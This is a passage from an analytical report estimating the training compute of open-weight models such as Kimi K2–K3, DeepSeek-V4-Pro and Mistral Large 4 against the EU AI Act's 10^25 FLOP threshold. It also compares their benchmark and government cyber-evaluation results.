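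Generating these examples, including failed attempts, probably added little to the compute that counts toward the EU threshold. If Moonshot kept 50,000 examples of 20,000 tokens each and discarded nine attempts for each one it kept, the models generated ten billion tokens. With a 72-billion-parameter model, that would take about 1.4 x 10^21 FLOP, under 0.1% of the total. Moonshot didn't publish the compute for reinforcement learning, but even ten times the highest estimate for R1 would bring K2's total to only about 6 x 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

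### Moonshot's own results

Moonshot compared K2 with other models in their non-thinking modes. The SWE-bench Verified scores in the table are for the version in which the model works as an agent with editing tools. In Tau2 telecom, the model handles support requests from a simulated customer. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4.1 |
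|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 38.8 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 54.6 |
| Tau2 telecom | 65.8 | 32.5 | 45.2 | 57.0 | 38.6 |
| Tau2 retail | 70.6 | 69.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 53.7 | 46.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 44.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.1 | 68.4 | 70.0 | 74.9 | 66.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.1 | 81.2 | 83.7 | 86.6 | 81.8 |

K2 beat DeepSeek-V3 by 27 points on a software repair test, and V3's training used no more compute than K2's. K2 trailed Anthropic's two Claude models by about seven points on the same test, and Anthropic reported the Claude scores itself. The comparison excludes every model's reasoning mode, so it shows less about how K2 stood against the most capable systems of July 2025. On 17 July, K2 ranked fifth overall on Chatbot Arena and first among open-weight models, based on just over 3,000 votes.

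### CAISI's tests of K2 Thinking

Moonshot released K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. The model reasons between tool calls, and *Top Agentic Results, Open Weights* describes it making hundreds of calls in a row. According to NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, Moonshot has not disclosed the model's training data. Moonshot has also not disclosed how much compute the added training took.

That month CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ran the model on eight benchmarks in four areas, using the same method as in its DeepSeek evaluation. Scores are the percentage of tasks solved. MMMLU is a multilingual version of MMLU, and the last two rows are mathematics competitions.

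| Benchmark | K2 Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 50.5 | 36.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 56.2 | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 89.3 | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| MMMLU | 83.2 | 82.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 |
| GPQA | 83.8 | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 |
| SMT 2025 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
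| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 84.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 |

CAISI called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It beat Claude Opus 4 on science questions and both maths tests, and GPT-5 on one maths test. It trailed both American models on hacking and software, though they were already several months old. It also beat OpenAI's gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks.

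The two sets of results differ most on software repair. Moonshot reported 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified for the original K2, while CAISI measured 56.2% for its successor, which should have been better. CAISI's set-up seems to produce lower scores in general, since Opus 4 also scored lower, at 66.7% against the 72.5% Anthropic reported. But Opus 4's lead over Moonshot's model was 6.7 points in Moonshot's table and 10.5 in CAISI's, so differences in set-up don't explain the whole gap.

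Other outside tests disagree. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025) reported that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, placed K2 Thinking just behind GPT-5. Vals AI's *Kimi K2 Thinking* gives the model 51.0% on its own index and ranks it 26th out of 34. The Vals ranking can include models released after K2 Thinking, so it is weak evidence of where the model stood in November 2025. CAISI's results are more useful for classification because they separate the skills, and K2 Thinking was furthest behind in the skills most relevant to serious harm.

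### K2.5 and K2.6 add to the count

Willison (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, quotes Moonshot's statement that K2.5, released in January 2026, continued K2's pre-training over "approximately 15T mixed visual and text tokens". If those tokens came on top of the original 15.5 trillion, as the wording suggests, they added

6 x (3.26 x 10^10) x (1.5 x 10^13) ≈ 2.9 x 10^24 FLOP,

and K2.5's cumulative total is about 6.0 x 10^24, or 6.7 x 10^24 with the allowance for attention. The sum is the same whether the Commission treats K2.5 as a later stage of K2 or as a new model, but the deadline may not be, since only a stage of K2 would share its extra time until August 2027.

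K2.6 followed in April 2026 with the same number of active parameters, and there is no published evidence of another long pre-training stage. A stage as long as K2.5's would have brought the total to between 8.9 x 10^24 and 1.0 x 10^25 FLOP, at or just under the threshold.

| Release | Pre-training compute so far (FLOP) | SWE-bench Verified | GPQA Diamond | Who tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2, July 2025 | 3.0 x 10^24 | 65.8 | 75.1 | Moonshot |
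| K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 3.0 x 10^24 | 56.2 | 83.8 | CAISI |
| K2.5, January 2026 | 6.0 x 10^24 | 76.8 | 87.6 | Moonshot |
| K2.6, April 2026 | 6.0 x 10^24, if no more pre-training | 80.2 | 90.5 | Moonshot |

The K2.5 scores are from CodeSOTA's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which copies results from Moonshot's paper. The K2.6 scores are from Apidog, a software vendor that repeats Moonshot's announcement.

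Both models can split a task among several copies of themselves that work in parallel, which Moonshot calls an agent swarm. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* model card reports that, on its own, K2.5 scored 60.6% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Without further training, it scored 74.9% with software that manages its working memory and 78.4% as a swarm.

Moonshot's figures put K2.6 level with the closed models of early 2026. Labellerr's *Kimi K2.6 Is Open to Everyone* reproduces a table in which K2.6 scored 83.2% on BrowseComp, between GPT-5.4 (82.7%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (83.7%), with Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead at 85.9%. Codersera (2026), another vendor, reported in May that Artificial Analysis gave K2.6 54 points on its index, the best score of any open-weight model and three points behind the leading closed ones. Even a gap that small would exclude K2.6 under a literal reading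 of Article 3(64).

### Where the indicators disagree

K2 is the clearest test of the Act's two routes to classifying a model as having systemic risk, because its size suggests that it should be classified and its training compute suggests that it shouldn't. A dense model with a trillion parameters would have passed 10^25 FLOP after about 1.6 trillion tokens, a tenth of what K2 trained on. Annex XIII lists the number of parameters as a criterion for designation, but the Act doesn't specify whether that means stored or active parameters. K2 is one of the largest models of its time by stored parameters, but it has fewer active parameters than V3.

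Kimi K2's agentic skills are a stronger reason to scrutinize it than its size. A model that can repair software and make hundreds of tool calls without help can do more damage than one that only answers questions, and K2 was near the frontier in agentic tasks at release. CAISI's hacking results weaken the case for scrutinizing K2 Thinking, which solved 40.0% of Cybench tasks, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

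Despite K2's reputation, download figures give the Commission little basis for treating K2 Thinking as unusually widespread. A month after release, it had 10% as many downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same point, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. These figures understate its reach by an unknown amount because they miss people who use the model through Moonshot's own service or another company's servers.

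## DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4: the larger models of 2026

K2.6 could have come close to 10^25 FLOP only if Moonshot had repeated a long pre-training stage. The larger models that followed reached or nearly reached that threshold without repeats because their developers used more active parameters and, in DeepSeek's case, more than doubled the training data.

### Counting DeepSeek-V4-Pro

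DeepSeek released a preview of V4-Pro on 24 April 2026 and the official version, V4-Pro-0813, on 13 August, according to SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches AI hardware. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), also covers a smaller model, V4-Flash.

| Model | Stored parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Shortcut estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 x 10^24 |
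| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 x 10^24 |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 x 10^24 |

V4-Pro has 61 layers, like V3. Each layer has 384 routed experts and one shared expert, all half as wide again as V3's, and a token goes through six of the routed ones instead of eight. The experts that one token uses come to

7 experts x 66 million x 61 layers ≈ 28 billion parameters,

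and the attention layers and other shared parts supply the remaining 21 billion. V4-Pro's pre-training is then

6 x (4.9 x 10^10) x (3.3 x 10^13) ≈ 9.7 x 10^24 FLOP,

about 3% below the threshold. One trillion more tokens would have taken it over.

The shortcut isn't accurate to 3%. DeepSeek rounded both inputs, and the rounding alone allows anything from 9.5 x 10^24 to just under 10^25. The formula also omits the part of attention that depends on text length. V4 compresses earlier text into fewer entries, and in about half its layers each token attends to the 1,024 most relevant ones. By a rough count from the published settings, this takes about 24 billion operations per token, 8% on top of the shortcut's 294 billion. The true addition is smaller because tokens near the start of a document have fewer entries to attend to. It would still bring the total to 10^25 if the average token had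 about 380 entries, equivalent to some 1,500 tokens of earlier text.

A footnote in the European Commission's Guidelines is meant to specify when this part is negligible, but it seems to contain an error. It requires the number of parameters to be well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Every language model meets that condition, since even a million-token input requires only more than about 83,000 parameters. The condition makes sense if applied to a model's width, the count of numbers that represent each token, which is 7,168 in V4-Pro. DeepSeek lengthened its training passages from 4,000 tokens to a million, and one twelfth of even 64,000 is about 5,300, which is not far below V4-Pro's width.

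| Item | Rough effect on V4-Pro's count (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Gap between the shortcut and the threshold | 3.0 x 10^23 |
| Attention to selected entries, if all documents were long | +8.0 x 10^23 |
| Extra module that predicts the token after next | +3.4 x 10^23 |
| Input table, which the model only looks up | -1.8 x 10^23 |
| Muon updates, at five rounds each | +0.4 x 10^23 |
| Rounding of DeepSeek's published inputs | ±2.5 x 10^23 |

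These items bring the total to 1.07 x 10^25 FLOP with the full attention cost, or 1.01 x 10^25 with a quarter of it. If DeepSeek's 49 billion already includes the prediction module, the lower figure falls to 9.8 x 10^24. V4-Pro's pre-training therefore probably exceeded the threshold, but by too little for an outsider to be sure.

Two parts of the run are harder to count. When the training loss jumped, DeepSeek's software returned to an earlier state and resumed training from there. The Guidelines don't specify whether the undone steps still count. For a while after each jump, the software also ran an extra forward pass to choose the experts in advance. That pass takes a third as many operations as a full training pass, so running it for about 9% of training would have closed the 3% gap. DeepSeek calls the overhead negligible, which suggests the pass ran for much less time.

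DeepSeek also recalculated some intermediate results to save memory, and the Commission lets providers leave those operations out of their compute counts. A count based on chip readings would include them unless the provider subtracted them.

### Post-training could close the gap alone

On the Commission's assumptions for an H100 chip, the 3.0 x 10^23 FLOP gap equals about 167,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek used 147,000 on R1, and V4-Pro's post-training was more elaborate than R1's. DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics, coding or agentic work, using fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then merged more than ten of these into one model by distillation, in which the final model learned from its own answers, as Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models had.

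Much of this may not count, because the exclusion for parent models applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which seems to cover V4's specialists. If each specialist's reinforcement learning used 53 billion tokens, the high guess for R1-Zero, it would have taken about 2.6 x 10^22 FLOP. Twelve specialists would then have used 3.1 x 10^23, slightly more than the gap between the shortcut figure and the threshold. The merging step does count, since it updates the final model's parameters, but it would have needed about 600 billion tokens to close that gap.

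The Commission's rules conflict on another part of V4's training. DeepSeek dropped separate reward models for answers that no program can check. V4 grades these answers itself, a skill DeepSeek also trained by reinforcement learning. The Commission excludes the training of reward models, even when the reward model is the model concerned, but includes any compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. Both rules cover the compute used to train V4's grading.

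### What the 30% margin does near the threshold

With the 30% error that the European Commission allows, a reported figure of 9.7 x 10^24 could stand for a true value anywhere between 6.8 x 10^24 and 1.26 x 10^25. More generally, the threshold lies inside the margin of any estimate between

10^25 / 1.3 ≈ 7.7 x 10^24 and 10^25 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43 x 10^25 FLOP.

V3, R1, Qwen3 and the original K2 are all below this band on the likeliest estimates. V4-Pro is inside it.

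The duty to notify depends on the compute estimate, with no allowance for its margin of error. A provider must notify if its estimate is 1.01 x 10^25 FLOP, but not if it is 9.7 x 10^24. For V4-Pro, a few technical corrections determine which of those figures the estimate gives.

A provider's estimate must still be its best judgement, so the provider can't use the margin to pick the lowest defensible number. The Commission allows the margin because precise estimates are difficult, for example before training is complete. That reason is weaker once training has ended and the developer has its own logs. Providers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, so an official could ask DeepSeek why it left attention out of its estimate.

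### The duty to monitor and notify

A provider's estimate before pre-training covers all the compute it plans to use, so DeepSeek's could not have counted pre-training alone. If DeepSeek also planned 5 x 10^23 FLOP of post-training that counts toward the threshold, its estimated total would have exceeded 10^25 FLOP before training began.

A provider whose planned compute is below the threshold must still monitor the total, and it has two weeks to notify from when it learns that the total has passed or will pass the threshold. Waiting until the total passes the threshold is risky because a cluster of 10,000 H100s at 50% utilisation performs 3 x 10^23 FLOP in about 17 hours and 6 x 10^24 in two weeks.

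The notification must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. If the provider contests the stricter class, the European Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.05 x 10^25 FLOP has a better chance of avoiding that class than one at 5 x 10^25. A provider that fails to notify when required risks a fine and designation, and the stricter duties then apply from when the model met the condition, not from the date of the decision.

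Monitoring matters most for updates. Unless DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro-0813, the official version, from scratch, it belongs to the same lifecycle as the April preview, and any training that went into it adds to a total already near 10^25 FLOP. It came out eleven days after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. DeepSeek can't use the 2027 deadline for V4 because it released the model after 2 August 2025.

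Providers notify the Commission, and the Guidelines don't ask them to publish the notification. The public would learn of one from the company or from the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish. DeepSeek's published numbers don't show whether it notified the Commission, because they are consistent with total training compute on either side of the threshold.

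### How V4 performed

In April 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated V4-Pro on nine benchmarks and compared it with three American models (CAISI, 2026). The table shows results for seven of the nine. In PortBench, a private test, models rewrite software tools in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 measures abstract reasoning on mostly private puzzles. Scores are percentages except for the overall rating.

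| Benchmark | V4-Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 (estimated from a subset) | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 46 | no result | 63 | 79 |
| FrontierScience | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
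| Overall rating | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1,260 |

The overall rating comes from a statistical model, first developed for school exams, that estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty. The chance of success depends on the difference between the two. A 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4-Pro's.

V4-Pro came close to the leading models on well-known public tests in science and mathematics but fell far behind on hacking, abstract reasoning and PortBench. DeepSeek reported results about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI placed the model near GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's evidence is stronger because it fixed its set of benchmarks in advance and included tests that V4 can't have seen in training. It also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score, so a fault in its own set-up is unlikely. CAISI evaluated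 capability and cost, but not safeguards.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, also included V4-Pro when it compared the hacking abilities of open-weight and closed models. According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), it found that the gap had shrunk during the year.

DeepSeek's comparison of its base models, before post-training, shows the effect of the extra compute more clearly. V4-Flash beat the V3.2 base model on 17 of 24 tests, although V4-Flash's pre-training used only about three-quarters as much compute as V3's. V4-Pro used four times as much compute as V4-Flash and gained most in factual recall, scoring 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified against V4-Flash's 30.1%. V3.2 beat both newer models on BigCodeBench, a programming test. All of these figures are DeepSeek's own.

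### Kimi K3 probably exceeds the threshold

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and later published the weights. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI calls it the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a summary of the launch, listed the number of active parameters and the training data and methods as undisclosed. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, has since put the number of active parameters at 104 billion, more than three times K2's.

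The other dimensions on the card fit that size. K3 has 93 layers, all but one of them with experts. Each of those 92 layers has 896 routed experts and two shared ones, and the experts appear to work on a shortened list of 3,584 numbers per token instead of the usual 7,168. On that reading, each expert has about 33 million parameters, and

898 experts x 33 million x 92 layers ≈ 2.7 trillion,

or nearly the whole model. A token goes through 16 routed experts and the two shared ones.

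With 104 billion active parameters, K3 would reach the threshold after

10^25 / (6 x 1.04 x 10^11) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

Kimi K3's training compute is uncertain because its token count is unconfirmed. Bai and colleagues reported 15.5 trillion tokens for K2, and the same amount of text would put K3 at 9.7 x 10^24 FLOP, level with V4-Pro. But developers have since used much more data: K2.5 had apparently been trained on about 30 trillion tokens by January 2026, and V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion. K3 is probably over 10^25 FLOP, since it would be under only if Moonshot had trained its largest model on about half as much data as K2.5.

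Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's, measured by how much the model improves for a given amount of compute. The company could have used that gain to train with less compute or to get a much better model from more, and the claim doesn't show which it did.

K3's reinforcement learning may also have used enough compute to matter. CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a commentary on Moonshot's technical report, says that Moonshot trained K3 on agentic tasks in 51 million isolated environments. If each environment hosted one attempt of 20,000 tokens, generating the attempts and training on them would take about 8.5 x 10^23 FLOP. Attempts of 100,000 tokens would take 4.2 x 10^24 FLOP, more than all of K2's pre-training. These lengths are guesses, but even the shorter one gives several times the highest estimate for R1.

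The distillation exclusion could remove much of this too. According to third-party research notes on the report, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train specialists for different subjects and levels of effort, then merged them by distillation, much as DeepSeek did for V4. The most compute-intensive part of both companies' post-training may therefore fall outside the legal count.

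### How K3 performed in security tests

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested K3's hacking ability and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model's launch. They used two main tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. The Last Ones is a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a full attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

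| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | not given in the text |
| Flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | not given in the text | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | not given in the text | up to 7 of 10 |

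K3 beat GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking, but was well behind the American leaders. It still completed one attack on a simulated network, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own when told to do so and given initial access. The simulated network has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms, so a real network would be harder to attack.

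K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions keep them on. For an attacker, K3 therefore compares better with those public versions than the table suggests. K3's overall hacking rating is less certain than the others because the testers based it on ExploitBench alone.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. That would make sense if Moonshot did distill American models, since their public versions have safeguards against hacking requests and would supply few worked examples of attacks. The test results don't establish that distillation caused the gap.

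Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes how K3 used open-source tools to take a chip design from the first plan to final checks, work that normally takes a team of engineers months. This was a single demonstration, not a benchmark, and the design ran only in simulation.

### Mistral Large 4 and the same question in Europe

The French company Mistral AI is the European developer closest to this group. Its October 2026 model, Mistral Large 4, has 1.05 trillion stored parameters, about a third fewer than V4-Pro, and 49 billion active parameters, the same number as V4-Pro. It would therefore also reach 10^25 FLOP at 34 trillion tokens. The table's figures for K3 and Mistral Large 4 are based on the shortcut and the token counts of earlier models.

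| If the model trained on as many tokens as | Kimi K3 (FLOP) | Mistral Large 4 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| K2 (15.5 trillion) | 9.7 x 10^24 | 4.6 x 10^24 |
| K2.5, both stages (30.5 trillion) | 1.9 x 10^25 | 9.0 x 10^24 |
| V4-Pro (33 trillion) | 2.1 x 10^25 | 9.7 x 10^24 |
| Qwen3 (36 trillion) | 2.2 x 10^25 | 1.1 x 10^25 |

Mistral Large 4 would be clearly below the threshold if it was trained on fewer than 26 trillion tokens, and within the margin if on 26 to about 49 trillion.

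The counting rules and the two-week deadline are the same for companies in Paris and Hangzhou. Entering the stricter class adds slightly less paperwork for Mistral, because a provider established in the EU doesn't need to appoint a representative there.

### Why outsiders can't check the count

The 30% band gives a practical way to sort the models:

| Group | Models | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly below (under 7.7 x 10^24) | V4-Flash, and the likeliest estimates for V3, R1, Qwen3, K2 and K2.5 | Published tokens and active parameters |
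| Within the margin | V4-Pro | Published tokens and active parameters |
| Likely above 10^25 | Kimi K3 | Active parameters, and other developers' token counts |
| Not placed | Mistral Large 4 | Needs a token count |

The last two rows differ from the others only in token count. The downloaded files of an open-weight model show its active parameters but not how much text the developer used. The hardware method depends just as much on the developer's figures.

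Guessing the token count from a model's size doesn't work either. The rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per stored parameter came close for V3 and for V4-Pro, where it gives 32 trillion and the actual count was 33 trillion. For V4-Flash it gives under 6 trillion, but DeepSeek used 32 trillion. The rule would put K3 at 56 trillion tokens and 3.5 x 10^25 FLOP, but it can't support a legal finding when its estimate for V4-Flash is off by a factor of more than five.

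Even if Moonshot published a token count for K3, outsiders could not check it because, according to Neurohive, the company released its method for collecting the training data but not the data itself.

Annex XI of the AI Act requires technical documentation to include the compute used in training. But an open-source developer that estimates its model used less than 10^25 FLOP can treat itself as exempt from keeping that documentation, which an official would use to check the estimate. The Guidelines partly fill this gap by asking providers to document their assumptions, but the Guidelines are not binding. Outsiders can tell that V4-Pro is so close to the threshold only because DeepSeek voluntarily published its token count.

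## How well training compute predicts capability across these models

The table compares Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large dense model, with six mixture-of-experts releases. The compute column is an estimate that assumes six operations per active parameter per training token. GPQA Diamond scores are percentages. Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4 are missing because their developers have not published token counts.

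| Model | Release | Stored parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 x 10^25 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 x 10^24 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 to 3.6 x 10^24 | 71.5 |
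| Qwen3-235B-A22B | spring 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 x 10^24 | 71.1 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 x 10^24 | 75.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion | 32.6 billion | about 30.5 trillion | 6.0 x 10^24 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 x 10^24 | 90 |

Llama used four to thirteen times as much compute as the others but has the lowest score. The scores follow release dates much more closely than compute. K2, released seven months after V3, used slightly less compute and scored 16 points higher.

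The scores are not strictly comparable. DeepSeek tested Llama, V3 and R1, CAISI tested V4-Pro, and Alibaba and Moonshot reported the rest. R1 and Qwen3 also reasoned at length before answering, which helps on this test. But Llama, V3 and K2 answered directly, and K2 still beat Llama by 24 points with less than a tenth of the compute.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, argues that training compute is a sufficiently reliable predictor of performance for most existing language models because they share one architecture and differ mainly in size and amount of training data. Mixture-of-experts models weaken this argument because developers can add parameters to them without adding much compute.

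### Compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A single science test is a narrow basis for comparison, so the next table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, produces both the index and the table's estimates of training compute. GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 come from the Chinese company Z.ai.

| Model | Release | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
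|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | closed | 2.1 x 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | closed | 3.3 x 10^25 | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | open | 4.0 x 10^24 | 142.2 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | closed | 5.0 x 10^26 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (updated) | July 2025 | open | 4.8 x 10^24 | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | open | 4.9 x 10^24 | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | closed | 6.6 x 10^25 | 150.0 |
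| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | closed | 1.5 x 10^25 | 144.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | open | 4.4 x 10^24 | 141.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | open | 4.2 x 10^24 | 145.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | open | 4.2 x 10^24 | 146.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | open | 4.4 x 10^24 | 144.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | open | 5.8 x 10^24 | 148.2 |

All eight open-weight models in this table are below 10^25 FLOP and all five closed ones are above it. Across the 40 possible pairs of one closed and one open model, the model with more compute scored higher in 21, about as many as expected by chance.

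Many of the failures come from comparing models of different ages. GPT-4 scored lower in all eight of its pairs, each time against a model released at least two years later. Among the ten models released between late May and December 2025, the model above the threshold scored higher in 18 of 21 pairs. In the three exceptions, Qwen3-Max scored below K2 Thinking, V3.2 and Alibaba's own smaller Qwen3. Post-training may explain the last result, since Epoch AI scored a version of the smaller model that reasons at length.

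Training compute predicts the ranking of models from the same period fairly well, but a large difference in compute corresponds to a small difference in score. GPT-5 used about 14 times as much compute as the Qwen3 model released two weeks before it and scored 4 points higher. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap (146.4 to 157.6 for GPT-5, 142.3 to 153.0 for Qwen3).

The sample is also small and uneven. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max "speculative", and it gives none for several leading closed models of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Including those models could strengthen or weaken the pattern.

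### Weaker models caught, capable models missed

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, divide the threshold's mistakes into false positives and false negatives. A false positive is a model above the threshold that a fuller examination would leave out of the stricter class, and a false negative is a model below the threshold that belongs in that class. They wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, with support from members that include Amazon and Microsoft. According to the paper, these members bear no responsibility for its content.

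Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest false positive, but it became one only with time. When Meta released it in July 2024, there was a case for the stricter class, because it beat the May 2024 version of GPT-4o on graduate-level science and competition mathematics in DeepSeek's comparison. That case was already contestable. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found, using a private machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, that Llama reached GPT-4's level more than a year after GPT-4 did, by which time Anthropic's models had passed it. Five months after Llama's release, V3 outscored it on science, competition mathematics and software repair. Llama will be three years old by the 2027 deadline for Meta to comply with the Act.

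Similarly, GPT-4 led the field in March 2023 but now scores about 20 ECI points below Qwen3-235B-A22B, which is under the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Each new leading model raises the bar for high-impact capabilities, but an older model's training compute stays the same. Old models will therefore accumulate in the stricter class unless providers contest the presumption or the Commission raises the threshold.

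Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is over the threshold on Epoch AI's estimate, and its Qwen3-235B-A22B is at less than half of it. The two models score within a point of each other, but the law presumes high-impact capabilities only in the first. DeepSeek-V3.2 also scores within a point of Grok 4, which came out five months earlier and used roughly 120 times as much training compute.

Meyers and colleagues infer that lawmakers worried more about false negatives, because the Act makes it easier to add a model to the stricter class than to remove one. They think concern about Europe's competitiveness may since have shifted attention to false positives.

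### How far open-weight models trail

Whether the threshold should have caught a capable model below it depends on how close that model is to the leaders, which researchers usually measure as a lag in time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines this lag most simply, as the open model's release date minus the date when a closed model first reached the same score.

| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
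|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| ECI, average since January 2026 | the most capable at each date | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attacks | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | more than 7 months |

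Epoch AI puts the average gap between open-weight models and the frontier since January 2026 at 8 ECI points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated three months and 7 points, but the two point gaps aren't on the same scale. The earlier page compared its 7 points to the gap between o3 and GPT-5, which the later table puts at less than 3 points. The gap also varies by model. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier, in November.

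The UK institute's figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI's first public analysis of the question. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 need at least ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack also used to test Kimi K3, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5.

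AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. This understates V4-Pro's lag on the network attack, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and was not the best closed model of its time, so V4-Pro's lag behind the leaders there must be longer than seven months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and a model that knows how to carry out each step can still stall because it can't sustain a long plan.

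AISI lists other limits. It didn't tune its set-up for the open models, which probably understates their ability slightly, and the results cover only hacking skills. They also predate any open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded.

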